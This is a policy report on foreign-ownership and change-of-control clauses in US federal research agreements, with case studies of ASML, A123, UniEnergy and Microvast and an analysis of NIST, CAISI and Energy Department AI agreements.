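NASA's notice clause can protect existing results because NASA learns of the sale while the American owners still hold the technology. But the clause works only if the company agrees to an alternative. Two less prominent parts of the NASA terms offer firmer protection.

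One concerns data that NASA itself produces under a cooperative agreement. If the data would count as a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from the company, NASA marks it and keeps it confidential for up to five years. During that time the company may not disclose it to any third party without NASA's written approval. A new foreign parent should count as a third party, so the company would need approval to share the data with it. Enforcement would be difficult, because the parent can appoint the managers who are supposed to keep the data from it. But handing over the data without approval would breach the agreement, whereas the NIST template may allow it.

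The other concerns inventions under awards to larger firms. NASA often owns these inventions, and the company gets a free licence to use them. The licence extends to the company's domestic affiliates, so a foreign parent could not rely on it to use the invention in its own factories. The company generally needs NASA's approval to transfer the licence, except to a successor that takes over the relevant part of the business. A foreign buyer could use this exception by purchasing the business instead of the shares. The NIST template has a similar loophole.

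Berkeley protects results differently, by restricting where companies use them. Its partner must manufacture products based on the project's intellectual property substantially in the United States. The partner may not introduce a new process abroad before introducing it in the United States, or reduce its use there afterwards. For five years after the agreement ends, the Energy Department can ask for annual reports on how the company is using the inventions and whether it is meeting these commitments. These terms protect American jobs well but secrets fairly poorly, because a foreign owner could learn everything the company knows even though it could not openly move production overseas.

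The Public Health Service model agreement allows the partner to use NIH's confidential information only for the research plan and forbids disclosing it without consent. These restrictions last for three years after the agreement ends. This is better than the NIST template, which protects only the company's secrets. But the restrictions do not cover most of what a project produces, because the partner may share project data with its new parent company.

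Of these terms, NASA's restriction on its own data would probably add the most to a NIST CRADA. It applies before and after a takeover, requires no finding about control, and would still matter after NIST ended the research. The next most useful would be a duty to notify NIST of a proposed sale, which would let NIST terminate on its ordinary thirty days' notice before the buyer took over. Companies would want a promise of confidentiality before disclosing an unannounced deal.

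The table compares the agreements' terms on ownership with what the agencies can do regardless of those terms. It leaves out the Navy and Fermilab, whose rules are mainly about choosing a partner.

| Agreement | What triggers the term | Duty to notify | Agency's power | Effect on inventions | Effect on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CRADA, 2018 template | Control passes to a foreign company or government | Within 30 days after the change | End the agreement immediately | Company keeps its own inventions and its option on NIST's existing ones | No repayment, since NIST pays the company nothing |
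| NASA award terms, 2024 | A proposed transfer of project technology to a foreign firm, including by sale of the company | Timely notice before the transfer | Seek alternatives together with the company | None unless the two sides agree | None under this term |
| Small-business research awards | A change of ownership that the agency finds a national-security risk | Regular reports during the award | Require repayment | None | Company repays all it received from the agency under the award |
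| Berkeley Lab sample CRADA | No ownership trigger | None about ownership | End the agreement on 90 days' notice | Government keeps its licence, and the company must still manufacture in the US | Each side pays its share of the costs |
| NIH model CRADA | No ownership trigger | None about ownership | End the agreement on 60 days' notice | Company keeps its licence option | NIH can use the company's money for up to a year to pay costs already committed |

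## Foreign takeovers of government research partners

The Energy Department has dealt with foreign ownership or influence in four well-known cases, involving a chipmaking technology, two battery manufacturers and a battery that government scientists designed. Officials responded with contract terms, CFIUS reviews, licence conditions and funding decisions. The cases are well known because politicians or journalists objected, so they are not a representative sample. Most foreign takeovers of research partners probably attract no attention.

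### Admitting ASML to the research

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuit pattern on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In the late 1980s, Energy Department laboratories worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. They built partly on research by Hiroo Kinoshita at the Japanese company NTT, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

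When budget cuts ended the department's funding, Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company called EUV LLC to continue the work. In March 1997 it signed a CRADA with the Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. The chipmakers agreed to pay $250 million over three years, the full cost of the laboratories' EUV research. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that other American companies could join for at least $5 million. Members got the rights to the resulting intellectual property and access to more than 100 government researchers. The department kept a royalty-free right to use the technology for defence.

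The chipmakers still needed somebody to build the machines, and American manufacturers had less than 10 percent of the world market. According to a report for Congress, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin 1998), Nikon had 50 percent, Canon 29 percent and the Dutch company ASML 10 percent. EUV LLC was negotiating licences with several suppliers, including Nikon. Critics feared that Nikon would use taxpayer-funded technology to drive its American competitors out of business. Supporters replied that the chipmakers were paying for the research and should be free to choose the best supplier.

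The CRADA had a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which essentially required participants to use the research to support American manufacturing. The government stopped the consortium from licensing Japanese lithography companies, but ASML joined on conditions in 1999. It promised to build an American factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one and to buy 55 percent of the components for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers. It also agreed to share technology from the European EUV programme it led. Ernest Moniz, then under secretary of energy, said the factory would supply all of ASML's American sales, according to an EE Times article quoted in *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*. Infineon, a German chipmaker, soon negotiated access too, offering $10 million, although the Commerce Department objected.

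At this stage, the government relied on a contract term to set conditions for foreign participation. Its bargaining position was strongest before ASML joined. The promise about components covered machines that did not yet exist, and ASML shipped its first supposedly production-ready ones in 2013, nine years after the consortium closed. To enforce a promise like that, a government needs leverage that lasts longer than the research.

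### ASML's purchase of Silicon Valley Group

In October 2000 ASML announced a merger with Silicon Valley Group, a California company that had worked on optics for EUV and was the American machine-maker in the consortium's project. Chipmakers had wanted ASML in the project partly to avoid depending on a single supplier, so the merger threatened to undermine one reason for admitting it. *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics* (Bruns, 2001) valued the deal at $1.2 billion, while other reports put it at $1.6 billion.

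CFIUS decided whether the purchase could go ahead. CFIUS describes its current procedure in its annual report for 2025:

1. The companies file either a full notice or a shorter declaration. Filing is usually voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* lists exceptions for some deals that involve critical technologies or give a foreign government a substantial interest in a sensitive business. CFIUS can also open a review itself, even after the purchase.
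2. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration, after which it can clear the deal or ask for a full notice. It has 45 days to review a notice.
3. If CFIUS needs more time on a notice, it opens an investigation of up to 45 days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.
4. CFIUS clears the deal if it finds no unresolved risk to national security. If it does find a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions.
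5. If conditions would not be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, unless the companies abandon it first. The president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.
6. A cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", which means that the government will not review it again unless, for example, the companies gave false information or seriously broke their conditions.

ASML and Silicon Valley Group went through most of this process. They refiled their notice on 6 February 2001 (ASML, 2001). At the time, the first stage lasted 30 days rather than today's 45. CFIUS opened its 45-day investigation in early March. By 24 April the time had run out, and ASML told investors in *Presidential review required for approval of the merger* (2001) that the case would go to the president. The companies reached an agreement with CFIUS on 3 May, before the president's 15-day deadline.

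The agreement centred on Tinsley Laboratories, a subsidiary of about 120 people that polished optics, including some for spy satellites. ASML had six months to explore its options for Tinsley, including making a good-faith effort to sell it. If it could not find a buyer, it would have to run Tinsley under restrictions set by CFIUS (Semiconductor Digest, 2001). ASML completed the merger in May and sold Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics, a Massachusetts company, on 18 December (ASML, 2001).

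CFIUS had the satellite optics business returned to American ownership and let ASML keep the rest of Silicon Valley Group, which seems sensible for a committee that considers only national security. But the published conditions did not preserve an independent American maker of lithography machines. Today ASML has an effective monopoly on EUV machines, which sell for more than $120 million each, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. It is hard to say whether an independent Silicon Valley Group could have prevented that, since Nikon and Canon were much bigger in lithography and also fell behind.

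### What CFIUS can do for a research agency

CFIUS rarely stops a deal outright. Companies filed 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025, and presidents issued decisions on nine. CFIUS more often imposes conditions. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, it cleared 15 with an agreement to reduce the risk. Companies abandoned ten of the deals, three for commercial reasons.

Some of the conditions that CFIUS imposed or negotiated in 2025 would suit a research partner well. They limited the sharing of technical information with the foreign investor, restricted who could enter certain facilities, and set terms for handling government contracts. Such conditions could protect know-how that the company already has, which a right to terminate a CRADA cannot do. CFIUS agencies were monitoring compliance with 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits during the year.

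The CFIUS process can take much longer than the official timetable. Companies withdrew 61 of the 2025 notices and refiled 51 of them, often because they needed more time to consider the conditions CFIUS wanted. Refiling starts a new review. Lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total. NIST's notice period, by comparison, is thirty days.

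The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is a member of CFIUS, so officials there may know about a takeover months before it is complete. However, the law makes even the existence of a filing confidential, with limited exceptions. A NIST laboratory director might learn of the deal only from the press or the company, even while colleagues elsewhere in the department are reviewing it.

### A123's bankruptcy

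A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company that made lithium-ion batteries, had received $132 million of a $249.1 million Energy Department grant when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts conglomerate, won the auction for most of A123's assets with a $256.6 million bid. It beat a joint bid from Johnson Controls of Milwaukee and NEC of Tokyo, according to Skadden (2013), the law firm that represented A123.

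Navitas Systems, an Illinois company, bought A123's government business separately for $2.25 million, less than 1 percent of what Wanxiang paid for the rest. In *CFIUS clearance of controversial transaction demonstrates focus on national security not politics*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote that the split was most likely meant to make CFIUS approval easier. It could not tell whether the companies had come up with the idea themselves or taken a hint from officials.

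The bankruptcy judge approved the sale in December, but it still needed CFIUS approval. After using its first 30 days, CFIUS planned a 45-day investigation, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. On 29 January 2013 Wanxiang announced that it had approval, but the Treasury declined to confirm this (Chase 2013, *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale*). The new owner acquired A123's technology, commercial customer contracts, facilities in Michigan, Massachusetts and Missouri, and manufacturing operations in China, according to A123 Systems (2013).

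The Energy Department's leverage was mainly financial. Wanxiang would not get the remaining $117.1 million of the grant, Financier Worldwide reported. The department also said it had liens on A123's property and equipment, according to S&P Global. A lien can help the government recover money or machinery, but it does not stop a buyer from learning how the batteries work. CFIUS cleared the deal, and the separate sale covered the military contracts. Wanxiang still got the commercial technology that A123 had developed while it had federal support.

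Members of Congress were angry that a Chinese competitor could buy technology that taxpayers had helped fund. Their worry was reasonable, but some of the opposition had a commercial motive. Cleary Gottlieb cited press reports that Johnson Controls had hired lobbyists to rally politicians against Wanxiang's bid. The rival offer was partly Japanese, so it would also have brought in a foreign owner, though one from an allied country.

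### UniEnergy's licence

The UniEnergy case involved less money, but the government had much stronger legal rights. Scientists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory spent six years and more than $15 million developing a vanadium flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid. NPR's *The U.S. made a breakthrough battery discovery* (2022) reports that the lead scientist, Gary Yang, obtained a licence in 2012 and founded UniEnergy Technologies to make the batteries. The licence required UniEnergy to sell a certain number of batteries in the United States and to substantially manufacture those batteries there.

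Yang could not find American investors, so he turned to Dalian Rongke Power, a Chinese company, and its parent. Over the next few years, manufacturing increasingly moved to China. UniEnergy Technologies (2016) called Rongke its "strategic partner and affiliate" in a press release about a large battery in Dalian. UniEnergy also gave Rongke a sublicence to make the batteries in China, in 2017 according to NPR or 2016 according to the Energy Department's investigators. *DOE* (Storrow, 2022) reports that the laboratory approved the sublicence and that the investigators considered this consistent with American policy at the time.

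UniEnergy defaulted on a loan in 2020, and the lender sold its assets to Vanadis Power, a Dutch company. Transferring the licence required the government's approval. On 7 July 2021 a UniEnergy official emailed a manager at the laboratory that the deal was ready. The manager asked a second UniEnergy employee for confirmation, got it an hour and a half later, and the licence went to Vanadis. NPR could not establish whether anybody had checked where Vanadis would make the batteries, although the company's website gave the location as China.

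Forever Energy, an American company that wanted a licence of its own, had been warning officials for more than a year that UniEnergy was breaking its terms, but officials replied that UniEnergy was complying. The government terminated the licence in the summer of 2022, after NPR sent the department written questions.

The department's investigators blamed staff turnover, poor record-keeping and the laboratory's repeated leniency toward a struggling company. They concluded that the laboratory probably had reasonable grounds to refuse the transfer to Vanadis, although a refusal might have led to a lawsuit. Ending the licence earlier would also have been complicated, because UniEnergy had used it as collateral for the loan.

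This is the most discouraging of the four cases, because the government already had the power to act. The manufacturing condition applied whoever owned UniEnergy, so officials did not have to prove that Rongke controlled anything. They could also refuse a transfer before it happened, which is better than reacting afterwards. Officials eventually used the condition to terminate the licence, but only after a decade and a reporter's questions. By then Rongke was the leading manufacturer of these batteries, according to industry reports that NPR cited. Terminating a licence removes the legal permission to use an invention, but the manufacturer still knows how to make it.

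Department officials told NPR that their reviews often relied on "good faith disclosures" by companies. NIST similarly relies on its partners to report changes to Appendix A. The case suggests that whether the agency checks matters at least as much as what the contract says.

Yang's side has some merit. He told NPR that the United States lacked the supply chain he needed and that Chinese engineers were ahead in manufacturing large batteries. American investors had some reason to be cautious, since vanadium batteries largely lost out to cheaper lithium-ion ones. If the laboratory had enforced the licence strictly, the company might have failed sooner, but the laboratory could then have offered the design to somebody else.

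### Microvast's cancelled grant

The Energy Department acted earlier with Microvast, a Texas battery company. In October 2022 it selected Microvast and 19 other companies to negotiate grants worth $2.8 billion in total. Microvast's share was $200 million to make separators, the thin sheets that keep a battery's electrodes apart.

Lawmakers began asking about Microvast's ties to China. The House Science Committee (2023) cited the company's disclosure to investors that the Chinese government "exerts substantial influence" over how the company must do business and could intervene at any time. Senator John Barrasso said its founder and chief executive had taken part in a Chinese talent programme (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Barrasso to Granholm*). In February 2023 the Energy Department said the award was undergoing a "post-selection risk-based, due-diligence review" (Bloomberg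 Law, *Energy Department Cancels $200 Million Grant to Microvast*, 2023).

On 22 May the department told the committee that it was ending the negotiations. It gave no reason, even when Congress asked for one. Microvast denied any links to the Chinese government, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Microvast denies China state links as DOE cancels US$200 million grant application*. The decision also led Kentucky to hold back $21 million in incentives for a planned Microvast factory until the company explained what had happened, as Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky pauses incentives for battery maker whose federal loan was nixed* (2023) reported.

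The Department of Energy withheld the grant from Microvast by declining to sign the agreement. Nobody had bought the company, and the department did not have to show that a foreign government controlled it. The department said it was "not uncommon" for companies selected for negotiations to end up without a grant, according to Plant Services' *Battery manufacturer will not receive $200 million grant from DOE*.

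This was much cheaper than dealing with A123 after paying it $132 million. It was also less fair to the company, which lost a publicly announced award without learning exactly why. The disclosure is fairly weak evidence on its own, because companies with large operations in China commonly give investors similar warnings. It is impossible to judge whether the department had better evidence without knowing its reasons. As the committee pointed out, the department could have avoided much of the embarrassment by vetting companies before announcing their names.

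### Whether NIST's clause would have applied

None of these cases involved NIST, but they are a useful test of its clause. The table shows whether the clause's 2018 wording would have let an agency end a research agreement with each company at the time.

| Event | What decided the outcome | Would NIST's clause have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| ASML joins the EUV research, 1999 | Conditions for joining, backed by the CRADA's "net U.S. benefit" clause | No, because ASML was foreign when it joined |
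| ASML buys Silicon Valley Group, 2001 | CFIUS conditions | Yes, because control passed to a Dutch company |
| Wanxiang buys most of A123's assets, 2013 | CFIUS clearance, after a separate sale of the government business | Doubtful, because Wanxiang bought the assets and not the company |
| UniEnergy's licence passes to Vanadis, 2021 | The laboratory's approval, then termination of the licence in 2022 | Doubtful, because the licence changed hands and not the company |
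| The Energy Department rejects Microvast, 2023 | Funding decision | No, because there was no signed agreement and no new owner |

The clause clearly fits only one of the five events, ASML's merger. It would have added nothing to an agency's ability to end a CRADA on the ordinary thirty days' notice, because ASML announced the merger about seven months before completing it.

Rongke's investment in UniEnergy is harder to classify. CFIUS defines control roughly as the power to decide important matters. Rongke financed UniEnergy, made its batteries and hosted its engineers for months at a time, which suggests influence, but a commercial partner can do all of that without having control. To apply NIST's clause, an agency would have had to find out what rights Rongke had acquired with its investment, while under the manufacturing condition it only had to find out where UniEnergy was making the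 batteries.

Five cases are too few to show how often the clause would be useful, and famous cases are probably a poor guide because the quiet purchases that suit the clause best would rarely reach a congressional committee or NPR. Still, foreign companies gained access in these cases by joining a project, buying assets and taking over a licence. An agency that watched only for share purchases would have missed most of these routes.

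### The record of the clause's use

None of the accounts of these cases mentions an agency ending an agreement under a foreign-control termination clause. This is not surprising, because the Energy Department ran the programmes and its model CRADA apparently had no separate article on changes of ownership. Schacht and McLoughlin's list of the model's usual contents in 1998 includes export control, American competitiveness and termination, but not change of control.

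The lack of public reports is very weak evidence about how often NIST has used its own clause. NIST has thousands of CRADAs, and the end of a small one would probably not make the news. The company would also have little reason to publicise it. NIST could also respond to a takeover by ending the agreement with ordinary notice, which requires no explanation, so even a complete list of terminated agreements might not show why they ended.

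It would be somewhat surprising if an agency had used the clause to remove a well-known company from a major project because of a foreign buyer and nobody had noticed. The company's investors and members of Congress would probably have talked about it, as they did with A123 and Microvast.

The clause could be useful even if it has never led to a termination. A count of terminations would miss any buyer that approached NIST before a purchase and any company that turned down a foreign investor to protect its research, although such cases are probably rare. NIST could answer part of the question by publishing how many changes of ownership its partners report each year and how it responded.

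## Which AI research agreements contain such a clause

Some frontier AI developers have signed an agreement with a foreign-control clause. NIST put one in the 2023 agreement for its AI consortium, whose members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The clause has little effect there because the consortium mostly does work that NIST intends to publish. Developers also have agreements that let the government test their unreleased models. These agreements matter much more, but the public doesn't know whether they contain the clause.

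| Agreement | Public text | Term on foreign control |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI consortium, 2023 | Yes | NIST may end the agreement immediately |
| NIST AI consortium, as amended in 2026 | None known | Unknown, probably unchanged |
| CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, since renegotiated | NIST declined to release the 2024 texts | Unknown |
| CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | None known | Unknown |
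| CAISI's CRADA with OpenMined, a software non-profit, 2026 | None known | Unknown, probably the standard clause |
| Federal voluntary framework for testing AI, 2026 | Government refused to release key documents | Unknown |
| Energy Department's sample agreement for Genesis Mission awards, 2026 | Yes | Ban on ownership or control by certain countries |

### The 2023 consortium agreement

NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, and its work began in January 2024. It launched with about 200 members and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to say what the members achieved.

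Under the research terms, a foreign buyer would gain little from acquiring a member. Inventions go into the public domain, so the buyer would inherit no licence option. NIST plans to publish the results, so the buyer would at most get them early. The agreement also excludes testing of specific models where that would raise security concerns, which is the work a hostile government would most like to see.

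The buyer of a consortium member gets little more than contact with NIST's specialists and an early look at some drafts, which is less than the buyer of the sensor company gets.

A foreign organisation can also apply for membership itself, so it doesn't need to buy an American AI company to attend meetings about measurement. Membership is free, and NIST estimates that the application takes about five minutes.

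The clause protects NIST's choice of members, because an organisation that NIST would have rejected could otherwise join by buying an existing member. This protection is sensible, but one unwelcome member in a group of 280 would probably do little harm.

### The relaunch in May 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and widened its purpose to include AI innovation, AI adoption and promoting the use of American AI. This followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August. By October, its application page mostly used "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

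Four of the six task groups do work that would be of little use to a spy. They prepare early drafts of testing standards, a tool kit for assessing AI risks, a list of gaps in the science of evaluation, and templates for documenting datasets and models. The other two groups work closer to national security, and a foreign intelligence service could learn something from either, especially if members discuss unfixed weaknesses. One works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on the flaws of language models used for intelligence analysis, such as leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack. The other shares methods for evaluating AI in areas relevant to chemical and biological security.

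According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, any research related to national security will happen in separate groups. NIST alone will decide who takes part, and participants must meet additional research security requirements. NIST postponed setting the requirements for classified and other national-security work until after the launch, so it is unclear how strict they are or whether they cover the two existing groups.

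These rules could be more useful than the foreign-control clause, which only lets NIST end the whole agreement or leave it in place. If a foreign company bought a member, NIST could presumably use the rules to keep that member out of a sensitive group while letting it continue to write documentation templates.

NIST welcomes foreign applicants and vets everyone who applies. On the application form, organisations give their name and address, state whether they are based outside the United States, and describe their expertise and who would work on the project. The form has no question about owners, so an American subsidiary of a foreign group looks much like any other American company at that stage. NIST would have to learn about the foreign parent during its vetting or from what the company certifies when it signs.

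Members must also name in the agreement everyone who takes part, including people who only help informally. A new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. A foreign owner therefore could not send its own staff to the consortium without NIST's signature, though it could still ask the staff already taking part what they had heard.

The new agreement probably still contains the clause, but nobody outside the process can be sure, because NIST gives the agreement only to applicants who qualify and there is no known public copy. NIST used the clause in the food-testing consortium it announced the same month, and an amendment normally leaves unchanged whatever it does not mention. New members sign a complete agreement instead of an amendment, so NIST could easily have dropped the clause for them, but it has little reason to give up a power when keeping it has no downside.

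Under one publicly known change, members may now describe the consortium only in a short statement written by NIST, which will take "appropriate action" against those who say more. Members must also send NIST a draft of any opinion piece before publishing it. These limits would make it slightly less likely that anyone would hear about it if NIST removed a member because of its new owner.

### CAISI's agreements with AI developers

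CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reached its first agreements with frontier developers in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding (MOUs). They set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate the models and reduce their risks.

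NIST would not release the memoranda. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part in evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

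The announcement does not mention ownership or termination. NIST usually includes a foreign-control termination clause in CRADAs, but the 2024 agreements were MOUs, so its usual practice is not enough to conclude that they contain one.

It is less clear whether the 2026 agreements with the three developers are CRADAs. When CAISI signed with OpenMined in March, it called the contract a CRADA in the headline. Less than six weeks later, it called the contracts with the developers only "agreements", which is weak evidence that they are not CRADAs. NIST also said it had drafted them to be flexible enough to keep up with AI, and a CRADA with pages of patent terms would not obviously provide that flexibility.

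There is still reason to expect some term on foreign control, because CAISI renegotiated when the government was worried about foreign access to research, and its lawyers had a ready-made clause to copy. The classified testing also suggests such a term, but not strongly. If a developer's own staff needed access to classified information, the FOCI rules would apply to the company whatever the agreement said. If only government staff work in the classified setting, the company may not need a clearance. The 2024 memoranda probably lack the clause, and the newer agreements may or may not contain it.

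The case for the clause is also more complicated for a testing agreement than for an ordinary CRADA. Ending the agreement would keep a new owner from learning more about the government's tests, but the government could lose its access to the model.

NIST's reason for secrecy is a good reason to withhold some of the agreements' contents. For example, a developer would not want its competitors to know when it plans to hand over a new model. But it is a poor reason to withhold a termination clause, because NIST has used nearly the same sentence in its public templates since at least 2009. NIST could say whether the agreements include the clause without revealing anything about any developer's models.

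The secrecy mainly keeps the public from finding out whether the government has planned for a foreign takeover. The clause would still work, because NIST and the company both have the text, and a company for sale would normally show it to the buyer's lawyers.

### The CRADA with OpenMined

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops open-source software for computing on data that its owners do not want to share. Under a CRADA that CAISI announced on 27 March 2026, the two organizations are studying how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the agreement's purpose but not its terms.

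CAISI probably started from NIST's standard template, which contains the clause. But the template lets the two sides record exceptions and changes, so the final version may differ.

The one CAISI agreement that probably has the clause is with OpenMined, a charity that is unlikely to be taken over. It has no shares for a foreign company to buy, so control would have to pass in some other way, such as a donor getting the right to choose most of the directors. OpenMined's software is also open source, so a foreign government could download it without taking over the organization.

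The research may do more for security than the clause does. If evaluators could test a model without seeing its inner workings or showing the developer the questions, each side would learn less about the other's secrets, and a new foreign owner would inherit less. This depends on the methods working for large models and realistic tests.

### The voluntary testing framework

The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter, dated 9 September, asking the president to make the framework public. The letter described a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier AI.

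The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The framework could therefore contain detailed rules on foreign ownership or none. A right to terminate would probably add little, since either side can easily leave a voluntary arrangement. A duty to report new owners would be more useful. Without one, the government could keep discussing a model's weaknesses with a company for weeks before learning who now owned the company.

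### The Genesis Mission's sample agreement

The Energy Department has been much more open, publishing its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) for teams that win funding under the Genesis Mission. In the milestone-based version, the department pays the winner for completing steps such as preparing scientific data and training a model on it.

The sample agreement has no clause like NIST's that lets the Energy Department end the agreement when control passes to any foreign company or government, but it bans certain owners for as long as the agreement lasts. A "foreign country of concern" may not own or control the company that receives the award, its parent or the other members of the project team, and none of them may be "subject to the direction of" such a country. The list names China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, and the secretary of state or the Energy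 Department can add others. The department can do so by amending the agreement without the company's consent.

A separate rule excludes foreign entities from taking part unless the department grants a waiver. The term covers foreign governments, their state-owned companies, international organisations, and organisations that are not set up to do business in the United States and have no business premises there. An American subsidiary of a Japanese or French group would not be excluded.

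Suppose a Californian company wins an award to build a model for designing new materials. The company would clearly breach the ban if a Chinese state fund bought 60 percent of it. A Canadian group could buy the whole company without causing a breach, although NIST's clause would apply. An Emirati state fund could do the same, unless the department had added the United Arab Emirates to its list.

A private Chinese manufacturer is a harder case because the ban, read literally, concerns ownership or control by a country, not by a company. The department could make a decent argument that Chinese law makes such firms "subject to the direction of" the state, but adding "or a company based there" to the ban would have made that argument unnecessary. The sample also doesn't define ownership or control, so a 20 percent stake with a veto over the chief executive would raise the same problem as it does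 under NIST's clause.

The company must "immediately" tell the department's agreements officer about any change that increases ownership or control by a country of concern. The rule sets no minimum, so a 1 percent purchase by the Chinese fund should count. The company must also keep its research-security disclosures up to date, including disclosures of its foreign connections. It generally has fifteen business days to report a change, but it must give advance notice if the change relates to a country of concern. That requirement seems to cover a planned sale to a Chinese state company, so the department should learn of the sale before it is completed. Under NIST's template, the company could wait until thirty days after the sale.

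A company must also tell the department immediately if it or its parent plans to file for bankruptcy, or probably will. This matters because Wanxiang got A123's technology through a bankruptcy sale. The company cannot transfer the agreement to a buyer without the department's written consent, and the sample makes no exception for a buyer that takes over the whole business.

The department reviews each winning project for undue foreign influence after selection and throughout the work. This review is not limited to countries of concern, so the department could use it to examine the Canadian or the Emirati buyer. If it finds a risk, it can exclude a person or an organisation, restrict access to data, monitor the project more closely or change its scope. If it cannot reduce a significant risk enough, it may withhold a payment, take one back or end the agreement.

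This is a better set of choices than NIST gives itself. Most foreign investments call for something milder than termination, and a department that can restrict access to one dataset does not have to choose between ending the research and doing nothing. It can also recover money, which gives it leverage that a laboratory lacks under a CRADA.

The agreement is less clear about how fast the department could act. The article on research security gives no notice period for termination. The general article on termination lets either side leave without cause on thirty days' notice, as with NIST, but it has slower procedures for breaches. One requires the department to give the company at least thirty days to fix the problem, and another gives the company ten days to respond with a plan. A company that had just come under Chinese state ownership could argue that it was entitled to one of these procedures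 before losing its award. The department would presumably answer that the security article applies independently of the general one, and it could also give thirty days' notice in case that argument failed.

A company can appeal a termination to a senior official in the department, but not the result of a security review. If the review was the reason for the termination, the official might have very little left to decide. Microvast lost its grant without learning exactly why, and a company under this agreement could be in a similar position, though it would already have a signed contract.

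The Department of Energy accepted companies' assurances for years before it ended the agreement with UniEnergy's successor. The Genesis sample gives officials several ways to check for themselves, including site visits, access to project records and a yearly list of all project staff, though officials still have to review the list. The department added the list requirement between the edition it posted in March 2026 and the July edition, and kept the main ownership terms the same.

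The frontier developers in the Genesis Mission joined through separate MOUs, and the sample agreement is not evidence of what those contain. The sample agreement's terms would apply to a developer that won an award or joined a team that won one, because the ownership ban also covers team members. Even then, the signed version might differ, since the department planned to share editable copies during negotiations.

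The department's agreement has the clearest terms on foreign ownership, but like the NIST consortium, it covers fairly open work. The department intends it for unclassified research that can be released to the public, and winners will provide their models to scientists through a government cloud service. Some of the data can stay protected, so an unwelcome owner could still learn things that outsiders could not.

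### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

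None of these accounts mentions a term on foreign ownership. Such a term would be unusual in the accord, which covers how companies supervise their own AI and doesn't give them government research that the government might later want to withhold. Board oversight is the part of the accord most vulnerable to a foreign takeover, because a buyer with a majority of the votes could normally replace the board.

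## What the clause would do if a frontier AI developer came under foreign control

As far as the public record shows, no foreign company or government controls OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Foreign investors have invested heavily in all three companies, mostly without gaining much say in how they operate. A foreign takeover of a frontier developer is still hypothetical, and NIST's clause would apply to fewer kinds of takeover than one might expect.

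### Foreign money in the three companies

The largest publicly known foreign stake belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Singh reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13 percent of the company, a stake it valued at $99.6 billion in November 2026. The percentage may not grow much, because SoftBank was discussing an investment of only hundreds of millions of dollars in OpenAI's next funding round, according to a New York Times report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SoftBank's shrinking OpenAI check signals a shift in AI deal sizing* (2026).

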